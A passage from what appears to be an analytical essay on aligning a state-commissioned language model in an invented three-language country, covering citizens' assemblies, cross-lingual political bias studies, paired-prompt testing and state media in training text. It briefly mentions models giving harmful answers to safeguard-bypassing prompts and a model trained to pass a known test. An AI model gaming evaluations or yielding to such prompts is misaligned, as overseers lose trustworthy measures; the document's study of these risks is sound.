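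Zaghouani's own proposal would make that sort of evasion harder. Every draft would include a line listing the value conflicts that remain. Software would link each clause to the contributions behind it and test the link by rewriting the draft without them. Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresented them, and people from under-represented groups would get more challenges. No statement would stand until people had ratified it. The design has not yet been tested. Some people may also refuse to take part. Sharoff cites a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it.

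### AI delegates

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and vote. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents do this for them. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions by itself, write an opinion for them, rank the proposed statements and add new ones. The Schulze method picks the winning statement from the rankings. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points them to an action that may have misrepresented them.

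By May 2026, the site had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Low and colleagues scored the similarity of opinions within a discussion, with higher scores meaning more similar texts. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone scored 0.745, while those written after an interview on the specific subject scored 0.649. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began their opinions with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

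This suggests that an agent without specific instructions may express its underlying model's biases instead of its user's views. If that model learned mostly from text in A's language, delegates representing C speakers could move closer to A's account of the war without anyone intending it. A delegate's vote on X, Y and Z should therefore count only if its user has answered questions about the conflict and approved the ranking.

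Absent users also have less control than the correction tools appear to give them. When someone adds a statement, the website places it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agent reconsiders it. A statement that a C speaker has never seen could therefore start above some that they have considered and would accept.

### From a verdict to the model's behaviour

Engineers must turn an assembly's verdict into training data before it can change a model. If the assembly chooses Y, the engineers can record that Y is better than X and better than Z, and add these comparisons to the reward model's data. They can also write example conversations, in all three languages, in which the model gives Y, and fine-tune it on them.

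The data should also include how the votes were split. If engineers record only the verdict, a divided assembly will look unanimous, as divided annotators do under "majority wins" labelling. Recording only the verdict may be right for the official summary of the conflict, where the country has agreed to accept one answer, but it would be wrong for a question on which the model should show a range of views.

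The British assembly dealt with three questions an hour. At that rate, 100 contested questions would take 34 sessions, and citizens will ask far more than 100. One way to cover the rest is to turn the assembly's verdict into a principle, such as "When asked to sum up the conflict, say that citizens remember it differently and describe both accounts". Another model can then apply the principle to new questions. The assembly should vote on the wording alongside sample answers, because members who agree on a principle may disagree about what it requires.

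The other way is to combine a real assembly with a simulated jury. After the discussion, each member would rate several hundred answers, and engineers would train a jury model on the ratings. The model would then predict the judgments of people who had heard the evidence. When the predicted vote was close, or when the model had little data on C's members, engineers would send the question back to the assembly. With either approach, engineers should keep some verdicts out of training and use them to test whether the finished model behaves as the members decided.

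### Who could change the verdict

A ministry that runs a simulated jury can choose the verdict by choosing the jurors. Gordon and colleagues allow the jury to vary with the subject, for instance by seating more women when a comment concerns women. The same feature would let an official fill the jury with army veterans whenever someone asked about the war, on the grounds that they know the subject. Their software can also find the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse a decision. With seven A speakers, three B speakers and two C speakers, X beats Y by seven votes to five, and giving two of A's seats to C would reverse the result. If the state had to publish this smallest change for every contested question, people could see how much the result depended on its choice of jurors.

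With a real assembly, officials have less control over the votes but can still influence what the members hear. They might choose the experts, write the briefing papers or word the question as "How should the model describe the rebellion?" A committee with equal numbers from each language group and from the government and opposition could instead approve the experts, papers and wording. A government can also ignore the verdict, however fair the process was.

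Members of an assembly know what they decided, so they can ask the finished model about the conflict in their own languages and complain publicly if its answer differs from their decision. A simulated jury predicts the votes of raters who have not seen the question. To check one, an opposition party would need the ratings, the description of the seats and the prediction model, and would have to ask some of the original raters whether they agree with the votes the software cast for them.

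## Training and testing the model in every language

Suppose a citizens' assembly in the invented country chooses Y, and engineers write most of the training examples in A's language. The finished model may answer Y in A's language but still answer Z in B's or X in C's. Everyone uses the same weights, the numbers the model learned in training, but the answers depend on the language of the question.

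### One set of weights, several models

A language model learns by predicting text, so it tends to answer a question about the war with what speakers of the question's language have written. The same model can therefore give different accounts of the war in A's language and B's, even if nobody has told it who is asking.

Post-training may leave much of this in place. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, tested ten models on political texts in 37 languages. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* fragments, it is

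e^(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to fragment *i*. If every fragment had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. The models predicted the texts of far-right and nationalist parties less well than those of social-democratic parties. Results before and after instruction tuning were highly correlated, so Lerner and Yvon attribute the gap to pretraining. This is compatible with the finding by Bhatia and colleagues that fine-tuning quickly changes a model's stated opinions. A model can learn to state a new position and still write less fluently for one political camp than for another.

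Some values carry over between languages. *Geometry of Values* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, chose justice over autonomy in roughly 70% of test cases in every language. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) identified patterns in a model's internal activity that corresponded to values expressed in Chinese. Strengthening those patterns also shifted the model's answers in five other languages. But the paper describes the sharing as partial, so a correction made in A's language might have a weaker effect in B's and C's languages, and the model would have to be tested in those languages to measure the difference.

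### When only the language changes

The closest real parallel to the question about the conflict is a study of the war in Ukraine. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, assembled ten pairs of statements, each with one pro-Russian and one pro-Ukrainian version. One pair, for example, blames the invasion on NATO's expansion or on Russia's expansionist policy. Models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families rated their agreement with all 20 statements, ten times in each of 112 languages, which gave 67,200 scores. The measure was

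balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements,

on a scale from −100 to 100. The answers leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts:

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.72 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.31 |

Answers about the war also varied across the languages of countries outside it. Where the answers in a country's languages leaned more towards Russia, its public tended to view Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and its government tended to give Ukraine less aid (−0.71 across 41 donors). In the invented country, C took no side in the conflict, but the model might well lean towards X in C's language if most of what C speakers read about the conflict came from A's broadcasters.

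Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda entered the training text, but did not find any examples of it there. The models rated ready-made statements, so the study doesn't show how much their own descriptions of the war would differ.

*Same question, different history*, a study of contested inventions, used 75,896 open answers from 11 models in 12 languages. Models named Alexander Popov as an inventor of radio 85% of the time in Russian and about half the time in other languages. They named Bi Sheng, a Chinese pioneer of printing, 19 percentage points more often when asked in Chinese. Overall, asking in a claimant's associated language raised the odds of naming that claimant by 80%, and the effect grew with the number of official commemorations, such as holidays and statues. But models named Bell, the Wright brothers and Marconi at least 98% of the time in every language.

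If the conflict follows the same pattern, X would correspond to Marconi. A's account would appear in all three languages, while B's would appear reliably only in B's language.

Models' answers to ordinary political questions also differ between languages. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave seven openly available models the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 propositions that places people on an economic and a social scale. They used 14 languages and 11 wordings of each prompt. Larger models tended to be more left-wing and libertarian, especially in English, while Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian often departed from the trend. In the larger of two Aya Expanse models, 53 of the 91 language pairs differed significantly on the social scale. The smaller one had 28 such pairs, even though its answers were more scattered.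 A larger model can therefore look more uniform on a chart and still differ reliably between languages.

Whether a model gives a usable answer can also depend on the language. In the same study, a small Meta model failed to give one nearly 60 times as often in Russian as in English.

### Teaching the same behaviour three times

The obvious remedy is to train the model in all three languages. Translating A's examples is cheap, but it teaches the model to discuss A's concerns in B's and C's languages. B and C speakers should therefore write some of the examples, including follow-up questions their communities would ask. Engineers also need preference comparisons in each language, because a reward model trained on little of C's language may score answers in that language on fluency alone.

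A quicker method changes the model's internal activity while it answers. Gurgurov and colleagues averaged that activity for two opposing kinds of answer, took the difference between the averages, and used it to push the model towards one side. This shifted political answers in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French without retraining. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, however, a similar intervention lowered general knowledge scores, most of all in the humanities. *Geometry of Values* found that separately learned preferences did not combine reliably, so a model taught in this way to prefer Y to X and X to Z might still not prefer Y to Z.

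A state might hope that a home-built model would avoid the problem. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, tested that hope on ten models in six languages, with questions from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. China's Qwen2-72B did best in Chinese, with 85% against 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Elsewhere the national models lost, often badly:

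| Questions in | National model | Its score | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7% | 87.6% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8% | 72.7% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61.4% | 95.1% |

The small size of the Thai and Nordic models explains some of this. But both are adapted from Meta's Llama3-8B, which scored about one point higher than each of them on the local questions. Fifteen native speakers who rated answers without knowing which model wrote them reached broadly similar conclusions, although that is too few raters to rank models with close scores. The Thai and Nordic models were also two to three times as likely as Llama3-8B to produce harmful answers to prompts designed to bypass their safeguards.

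All these models are now old, and Chae and colleagues still see value in supporting languages that the large companies neglect. But the results mean that a state has to repeat its safety tests in every language after every local adaptation, because it can't assume that the original model's safeguards survived.

### Paired prompts and swapped names

To find out whether training worked, testers can ask questions that differ in only one respect and compare the answers. In the invented country, the procedure could go like this:

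1. Speakers of all three languages write pairs of prompts, such as a request for the best case for the government's school policy and another for the best case against it. Some should be angry in tone.
2. Translators put each pair into the other two languages and check the result by translating it back, as Afrobarometer's teams do, to catch changes such as a "rebellion" that comes back as a "riot".
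3. Testers make a second set by swapping names in otherwise identical prompts. In one version, police from A search a B speaker's shop without a warrant, and in the other, police from B search an A speaker's.
4. They put every prompt to the model several times in each language, in several wordings. Repeating the same prompt shows how much answers vary by chance.
5. Raters from every group judge the answers blind, with names masked where possible. Each rater sees only one version of a pair, in a language they read well.
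6. The testers publish results for each language and group, with the worst result beside the average.

The swap in step 3 works because the event is invented and the law is the same for both groups. Swapping real parties in a question about past corruption would be unfair if only one had been convicted. *Poli-Bias* (2026) swaps countries in legally equivalent scenarios for this reason. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs. No other model did so in more than 2.8%. A test that discarded refusals would have missed much of the unequal treatment.

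Testers must also keep opposite biases from cancelling out. If answers favour the government by 20 points in A's language and the opposition by 20 points in B's, the average bias is zero. Publishing the results for each language separately would reveal both biases.

Step 4 uses several wordings because small changes in phrasing can reverse a model's answer. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) shows a model switching from "no" to "yes" when a statement about state security was paraphrased. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) uses 300 test configurations per model to separate the effect of language from the effects of wording, answer format and other technical choices.

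Haller and colleagues also propose a steadier test. They showed models how each of 192 members of the Swiss parliament had answered 60 questions, then had the models predict the same person's answer to another. For each question,

bias = average predicted probability of "yes" − actual share who said "yes".

The average size of the bias was 28.7 percentage points for the smallest instruction-tuned Llama model and 5.0 for the largest. In the invented country, testers could calculate the bias separately for each group. If 70% of C speakers supported a policy and the model's predictions averaged 50%, the bias for C would be −20 points. The Swiss test used an English translation of the questionnaire, so a multilingual state would have to run the test in each language.

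### Published tests of even-handedness

AI companies already test models with paired prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A model grades whether both sides of a pair received equally deep and helpful answers. Scores for six models ranged from 66% for Meta's Llama 4 to 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for its predecessor.

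OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, covering each of 100 topics from five political angles. A model grader checks the responses for five faults, including political opinions stated as the model's own, fuller coverage of one side, and language that inflames the user's position. Bias was low on neutral prompts and moderate on emotionally charged ones, and strongly worded liberal prompts had the largest effect.

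High scores on these tests are only weak evidence that a model would be even-handed in a country with different parties. Anthropic's paired prompts mostly concern American politics, and OpenAI began by testing in American English. OpenAI reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, but the amount of bias could still differ by language.

Academic tests come closer to what the invented country needs. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs opposing people and ideas, such as Obama with Reagan and socialism with capitalism, and asks the model to both praise and criticise each. It scores tone separately from helpfulness, since a thorough answer can still be contemptuous in tone. The researchers also trained a model to be consistent in this way. *Polistemics* (2026) covers parties in Germany and the Netherlands and reports the gap between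 the best- and worst-treated party. With good information, German parties scored between 94% and 99%. When the relevant information was missing, one Qwen model's answers about the left-wing party Die Linke scored 28 points below those about the others. Small opposition parties in the invented country could face the same problem because less is written about them.

Most of these tests depend on model graders. Anthropic found that different graders agreed on 92% to 94% of even-handedness judgments, compared with 85% for human raters, but graders can agree and still be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. A grader could likewise pass a full essay on X paired with a polite evasion about Z.

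Graders may also be much worse in some languages. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy at judging values varied by 26 points between languages when it had only definitions. Detailed instructions tended to narrow such gaps. A state could use a model to grade thousands of answers but would need human raters in each language to check a sample.

### When the name is evidence

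Testers who swap names assume that the name should make no difference to the answer. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) had models rate the strength of the same argument under different names. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument 0.359 out of 1 when it came from the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.639 when it came from College Republicans. It gave a civil-rights argument 0.742 from CODEPINK and 0.721 from College Republicans. The size of the penalty seems to have depended on whether the group was expected to hold that view, since a general penalty on CODEPINK would have lowered both of its scores by the same amount. Loi found similar effects with German and Swiss organisations, though GPT-4o showed little sign of them.

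Loi also discusses an earlier experiment in which a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the statement was attributed to "a person from China". Vaguer labels have smaller effects. According to *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), attributing a text only to "a person" slightly lowered some models' agreement with it and slightly raised another's.

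The effect does not appear in every test. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), source labels changed people's ratings of fallacious comments but made no significant difference to the models' ratings. The author's identity may affect judgments less when the task is to find a logical error than when it is to rate an argument's overall strength.

Loi argues against training models to ignore sources altogether. If nobody can check a claim, it matters who made it and what they stood to lose. An army's admission that it shelled a village is better evidence than its denial. The model should apply the same rule to an admission by B's fighters, and judge a speaker's credibility separately from the strength of the argument. The testers in the invented country could therefore expect identical ratings when they swap the names on an argument, and equal treatment of both sides when they swap the names on testimony.

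### The average and the worst-served group

Suppose raters judge the model's answers to contested questions, and the share they approve is as follows:

| Group | Share of population | Approval | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 48.00 |
| B | 25% | 55% | 13.75 |
| C | 15% | 40% | 6.00 |
| Whole country | 100% | | 67.75 |

A ministry could truthfully announce that the nation approves of two thirds of the answers, although C speakers reject most of them. Judging new versions by the average could also favor changes that C speakers like less. If a new version raised A's approval to 90% and lowered C's to 30%, the average would rise to 72.25%. Publishing the lowest figure beside the average would show that C's approval had fallen.

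The lowest figure depends on which groups the testers count. A's 80% could be a weighted average of 95% approval among the governing party's supporters and 35% among opposition voters, since 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 35 = 80. A's opposition voters would be the worst-served group in the country, below C, but a table by language would not show this.

With small samples, the lowest measured approval rate also tends to fall below that group's true rate. If three groups each truly approved of 65% of answers and testers asked 100 people in each, the lowest result would average about 61%. Testers should therefore publish margins of error and repeat the test with new raters before concluding that one group is worse off.

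The 40% approval rate among C speakers could have two causes. The model may write worse answers in C's language, or C speakers may dislike what it says in any language. To find out which, testers can translate the model's answers from A's language into C's and mix them with answers it wrote in C's language. If C speakers approved of 58% of the translations and 40% of the others, better training in C's language might recover up to 18 points. The rest of the gap with A would probably reflect a disagreement about values, which more training data in C's language would not resolve.

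Averaging over languages hides as much variation as averaging over people. Anthropic's system card reports that Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on a knowledge test in 42 languages. A model that scored 95% in 41 of those languages and 53% in the other would have the same average. A state with three languages has no reason to leave out the score for any of them.

### Fault or local adaptation

Answers in different languages don't have to be translations of one another. A C speaker who asks for a folk song, a polite way to address a teacher or the nearest court that works in their language should get a local answer. A town with two names can appear under the one its residents use, perhaps with the other in brackets.

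A difference between languages is a fault if it changes a fact, a right or the help a person can get. The death toll, the right to an interpreter and the model's willingness to criticise ministers all have to be the same in all three languages. Once the country has settled on Y as its official summary, giving X in one language and Z in another is also a fault, even if each group prefers its own version.

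Emphasis is harder to judge. An answer in B's language might spend longer on the destroyed villages because its readers come from there. That seems acceptable if the answer also covers the rebels' attacks, and if an A speaker who asks about the villages gets the same information. The state should be willing to defend each version to all citizens. One way to check a version is to translate it into the other languages and ask raters from all groups whether it leaves out anything they would need to know.

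The study of inventions shows why making the answers match is not enough. A Russian speaker who asks about radio usually hears of both Marconi and Popov, while people who ask in other languages often hear only of Marconi. Making the Russian answers match the others would remove the discrepancy, but Russian speakers would then often not hear of Popov either. A ministry could do the same with the conflict by translating A's answers into B's and C's languages and announcing that the model now treats everyone alike. The model would pass any test that measured only consistency, because it would give X in all three languages. Testers therefore also have to compare each answer with what the public decided.

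Outsiders can run much of this test. An opposition party needs only access to the model, speakers of the three languages and a list of paired prompts. It should keep some of the prompts secret until it has collected the model's answers, because a ministry that knew the whole list could train the model to pass the test.

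## What the commissioning state can change

A ministry can change its model's behaviour without changing any votes by training the model to pass a known test. Voting rules and juries protect B and C from A's majority to differing degrees, but the ministry runs the process that uses them. How much the ministry may properly change depends on whom it is acting for.

### Who the principal is

In the invented country, a minister signs the contract for the model, so the commissioning principal could be the government of the day. Elected governments already set school curricula, and voters can remove a government if they dislike the results. The principal could also be the public, with the government acting only as its agent.

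The two readings differ when the government changes. The governing party has the support of 55.5% of the population. If its support among A speakers fell from 75% to 65% after a scandal, its overall support would fall to 49.5% and it could lose office, even though nobody had changed their mind about the war. On the first reading, the new government could replace X with Y or Z on its first day, but on the second it would need evidence that the public wanted a different answer.

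Elections also restrain the government less here than on a road-building programme, because voters may use the model to find out how the government has performed. A ministry that decides whether the model mentions court rulings against ministers controls some of the information voters will use to judge that ministry. It seems reasonable to let the government of the day decide which public services the model supports and how much to spend on the model. For contested values and the government's own record, the second reading is much easier to defend.

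### Whether a model's norms can coerce people

One argument for the second reading is that a model's built-in norms can coerce its users, and that only a democratic decision can justify this coercion. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) set out the argument and find difficulties at every step. They compare democratic approaches, in which the people affected choose a model's norms, with "epistocratic" ones, in which experts in ethics choose them.

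The argument starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about values, and about whether questions of value have correct answers at all. Because of this disagreement, imposing a norm can't be justified by its correctness, as it could be if everyone were certain the norm was correct. Democratic approaches try to supply a political justification instead. To show that these approaches succeed where experts fail, their supporters need four premises.

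1. **A model's norms can coerce its users.** The coercer would be whoever sets the norms, with the model as the means. Steingrüber and Baum compare this to an abusive partner who limits what someone can do with their bank account. But if an AI assistant refuses to buy meat, its user can buy the meat in person or use another assistant. The refusal becomes coercive only when the alternatives are missing or very costly.
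2. **This coercion would be unjustified.** Coercion normally needs a justification, and disagreement about values has removed the most direct one. Critics can reply that people who are so unsure about values have no right to be sure that coercion is wrong. A possible answer is that people can be more certain of some values than of others. There may also be another justification, since philosophers have proposed rules for acting under moral uncertainty. One such rule weights each moral theory by its credibility and picks the action with the highest total value.
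3. **A democratic procedure can justify it.** Every procedure rests on norms of its own, such as equal votes, and someone may reasonably reject those too. The people affected may also agree on so little that the agreed norms can't govern a model. Somebody then has to add more, and the original problem returns.
4. **Experts can't avoid or justify it.** They might avoid it by making sure that people can always choose among several models with different norms. They might also justify their choices with one of the rules for moral uncertainty.

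Steingrüber and Baum conclude that either approach alone may not be enough and suggest combining expert judgment with public input and safeguards against AI monopolies.

The first premise looks stronger for a state's model than for most commercial ones, because some citizens can't easily use another model. They include pupils whose schools require the state's model and B speakers who have to file compensation claims through it and find that it won't write "struggle for self-rule". C speakers may have the fewest alternatives, because companies have little commercial reason to support a small language. The state's model could therefore coerce these citizens, but merely annoy an adult who dislikes the official summary of the conflict and can ask another chatbot.

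Another defence of democratic approaches is that they produce better decisions. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this under strict conditions. If each voter independently has a 51% chance of picking the correct option, the majority in a group of 1,001 is right about 74% of the time, and in a group of 10,001 about 98%. But people who learned about the war from the same broadcasters do not judge independently, and the theorem assumes that a correct option exists.

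If the coercion argument works, it limits the ministry as much as it limits experts. A public vote can justify only what the public decided, so it no longer justifies the model's answer once an official has replaced Y with X.

### Ten powers

The ministry can intervene at ten points between planning the model and running it. The table lists them in order, with the protection that any of the rules for combining views would give.

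| Power | What the ministry could do | Would an aggregation rule limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | Ask the public about tone and politeness, and decide about the conflict itself | No |
| Eligibility | Require papers that many B and C speakers lost in the war | Partly. Maximin gives C full weight even if few C speakers take part, provided that they are typical |
| Seed statements | Fill the website with questions about jokes | Partly. Scoring support by named language group keeps B and C from disappearing into mixed clusters |
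| Candidate pool | Flood it with versions of X, or leave out Y | Partly. Maximin withstands copies, but no rule can choose a missing answer |
| Briefing material | Invite only experts who call the conflict a rebellion | No. Every rule counts the opinions people hold after the briefing |
| Acceptance of results | Adopt the convenient recommendations, or call another assembly | No |
| Training text | Publish X in large quantities in all three languages | No |
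| Judge model | Grade answers with a model that favours X | No |
| System prompt | Add a line prescribing X | No |
| Later updates | Change the model after the assembly has gone home | No |

The rules partly protect against three of the ten powers and detect none of them. A rule doesn't check its inputs and stops once it has produced a result, so it can't detect a biased briefing or a new system prompt. Remedies have to come from law, contracts and independent bodies.

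If the ministry can choose which jury's result to accept, it can defeat even a demanding voting threshold. Suppose a randomly drawn 12-person jury needs a two-thirds vote to adopt X, and jurors vote as their groups do. X passes 44% of the time. If the ministry can dismiss a jury and draw another, up to a total of three, the chance that at least one adopts X is 1 − 0.56³, or 82%. With juries of 100, that chance falls to about a quarter. Larger juries therefore help here, but a ban on repeat juries would help more.

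A judge model can outweigh the public by producing more data. Suppose the state weights the three groups equally, and two thirds of the public's comparisons then favour Y over X. Engineers then add nine machine comparisons for every human one, from a judge that picks X 70% of the time. Support for Y in the combined data is 0.1 × 0.67 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34, so X wins. The ministry could still truthfully say that it used every citizen's comparisons and weighted every group equally.

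Later updates can each change the model too little for testers to detect. If each monthly update made the model two percentage points less likely to mention court rulings against ministers, testers who asked 400 times before and after an update would probably miss the change, because their margin of error would be about seven points. After a year, the total fall would be 24 points. Testers therefore need to compare each version with the one the public approved, as well as with last month's.

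### Accepting part of the result

Governments have often invited public proposals and then chosen among them. In 2019 and 2020, 150 French people selected by lot drew up 149 proposals for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", and later accepted all but three. Ministers and parliament then weakened or postponed many of those he had accepted. In early 2021, the participants gave the government's handling of their proposals an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

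Members can therefore feel ignored even when a government adopts 98% of their proposals. Which proposals it drops matters, as does how much it changes the ones it keeps. A team led by the political scientist Joan Font followed 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spanish municipalities and found that authorities were less likely to carry out those that cost more or departed further from existing policy.

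If the invented country's assembly made 20 recommendations, the ministry could adopt 17 and announce that it had followed 85% of the public's advice. The three it rejected might be to use Y as the official summary, mention court rulings against ministers, and tell users when the system prompt changes.

Authoritarian governments also consult the public, and they sometimes follow the result closely. In 2005, officials in Zeguo, a township in eastern China, asked a random sample of residents to rank 30 possible building projects, and funded those that ranked highest. The residents had real influence over spending, but the officials could respect the result because they had already limited the options by writing the list. The French government, by contrast, left the remit fairly open and filtered the results.

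### Changing the text a model learns from

A government can also influence a model long before any assembly meets, even without a contract with the developer. The best evidence comes from Waight and colleagues, whose six linked studies include a retraining experiment and a 37-country audit.

The researchers first looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an openly available collection of web text for training models. They compared its documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection and roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned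 particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most of the text had spread elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked official sites would still have collected it.

Commercial developers don't publish their training text, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised the same material. The researchers gave five models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

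The third study, the retraining experiment, used a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had been trained on very little Chinese. The researchers retrained some copies on scripted news, some on unscripted news on similar topics in state-controlled media, and some on general Chinese web text. All three kinds of text made answers more favourable to the government, but scripted news had the largest effect. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after retraining on 64,000 scripted articles, the model described China as a democratic country. The effect spread most to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share written characters with the training text.

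This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training text themselves, so it provides the most direct evidence of causation. It probably overstates the effect the same articles would have in ordinary pretraining, because the model was trained on them last and later text tends to have a stronger effect.

In the fourth study, the researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants compared answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, translated so that they couldn't tell which language each came from. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. The fifth study found the same tendency with questions that users had asked a chatbot or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

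The sixth study, the 37-country audit, compared answers in each national language with answers in English. Each country is home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its language. The link with press freedom did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in those languages, so a general tendency to answer more positively in them does not explain it.

The researchers have since repeated the work on newer commercial models. *Cross-National Audit* reports the same relationship between press freedom and favourable answers for models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* calls the pattern for GPT-5.5 "unmistakable". The audit leaves out questions that a model refused, which makes some results harder to interpret because China's DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions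 and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%.

*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models have memorised more state media phrases than older ones. Part of that increase may come from a change in method, since only the newer models were instructed to continue the text without comment.

The link across countries is still a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and nobody can retrain GPT-5.5 without state media to see what changes. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies could be explained in other ways, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. That seems right for China, where they traced the text from scripts to training data and showed how it can affect a small model. For the other countries, they found the correlation but did not trace the text in this way.

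They expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot on a subject, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language with little other text and few speakers abroad. C's language could meet all these conditions if the state broadcaster is its main publisher. The ministry would only have to put its account of the war online, free and in consistent wording. The next models from any company, foreign or domestic, might then learn X in C's language.

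### State media in 136 countries

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (October 2026) shows how common these conditions are. Its dataset contains 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, all from collections used to train models. The researchers separated outlets under government editorial control from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

| Language | State media's share of web pages | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
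|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |

A high share of state media therefore does not prove propaganda. Independent public broadcasters supply much of the available text in Māori and Nynorsk, and models would probably handle those languages worse without it. A controlled outlet may also belong to a government outside the country where the language is spoken. For example, the researchers count the US agency that runs Radio Free Asia as controlled, because they apply each outlet's 2025 classification to its articles from every year.

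The dataset puts state media at 0.2% of Chinese-language web pages, compared with 1.64% in the earlier study by Waight and colleagues. The two used different collections and definitions, but copying probably explains much of the gap, because the newer dataset counts only pages on the outlets' own websites, while the earlier study also counted text that had spread elsewhere.

In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the latest rise happened because independent publishers began to block the programs that collect web text, while controlled outlets mostly did not. State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so the change matters less in English than it would in a language with little other text.

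Governments can also influence a model's answers after training. Many services search a collection of documents and base their answers on what they find. When the researchers had models do this with a country's state media, the answers on territorial disputes moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with English-language articles aimed at foreigners. A ministry that chose which documents its model searched could therefore change the model's account of the war without retraining it.

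### Direct rules on content

China's interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They ban content that promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or pornography, incites separatism, or undermines national unity. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The stated aims include the healthy development of the technology, national security and the protection of citizens' rights.

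The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China in any language, including Uyghur and Tibetan. The main objection is that they put political criticism in the same category as incitement to violence. The ban on undermining national unity resembles the statute that could remove Z in the invented country.

Chinese models answer political questions differently. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 gave a more pro-China response than OpenAI's GPT-4o to 99% of their prompts. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the rules and how much from the training text.

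The United States has so far used its buying power. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of an ideology. It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. One failure the order cites is a model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers in images. The order states that the government should hesitate to regulate private models but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda.

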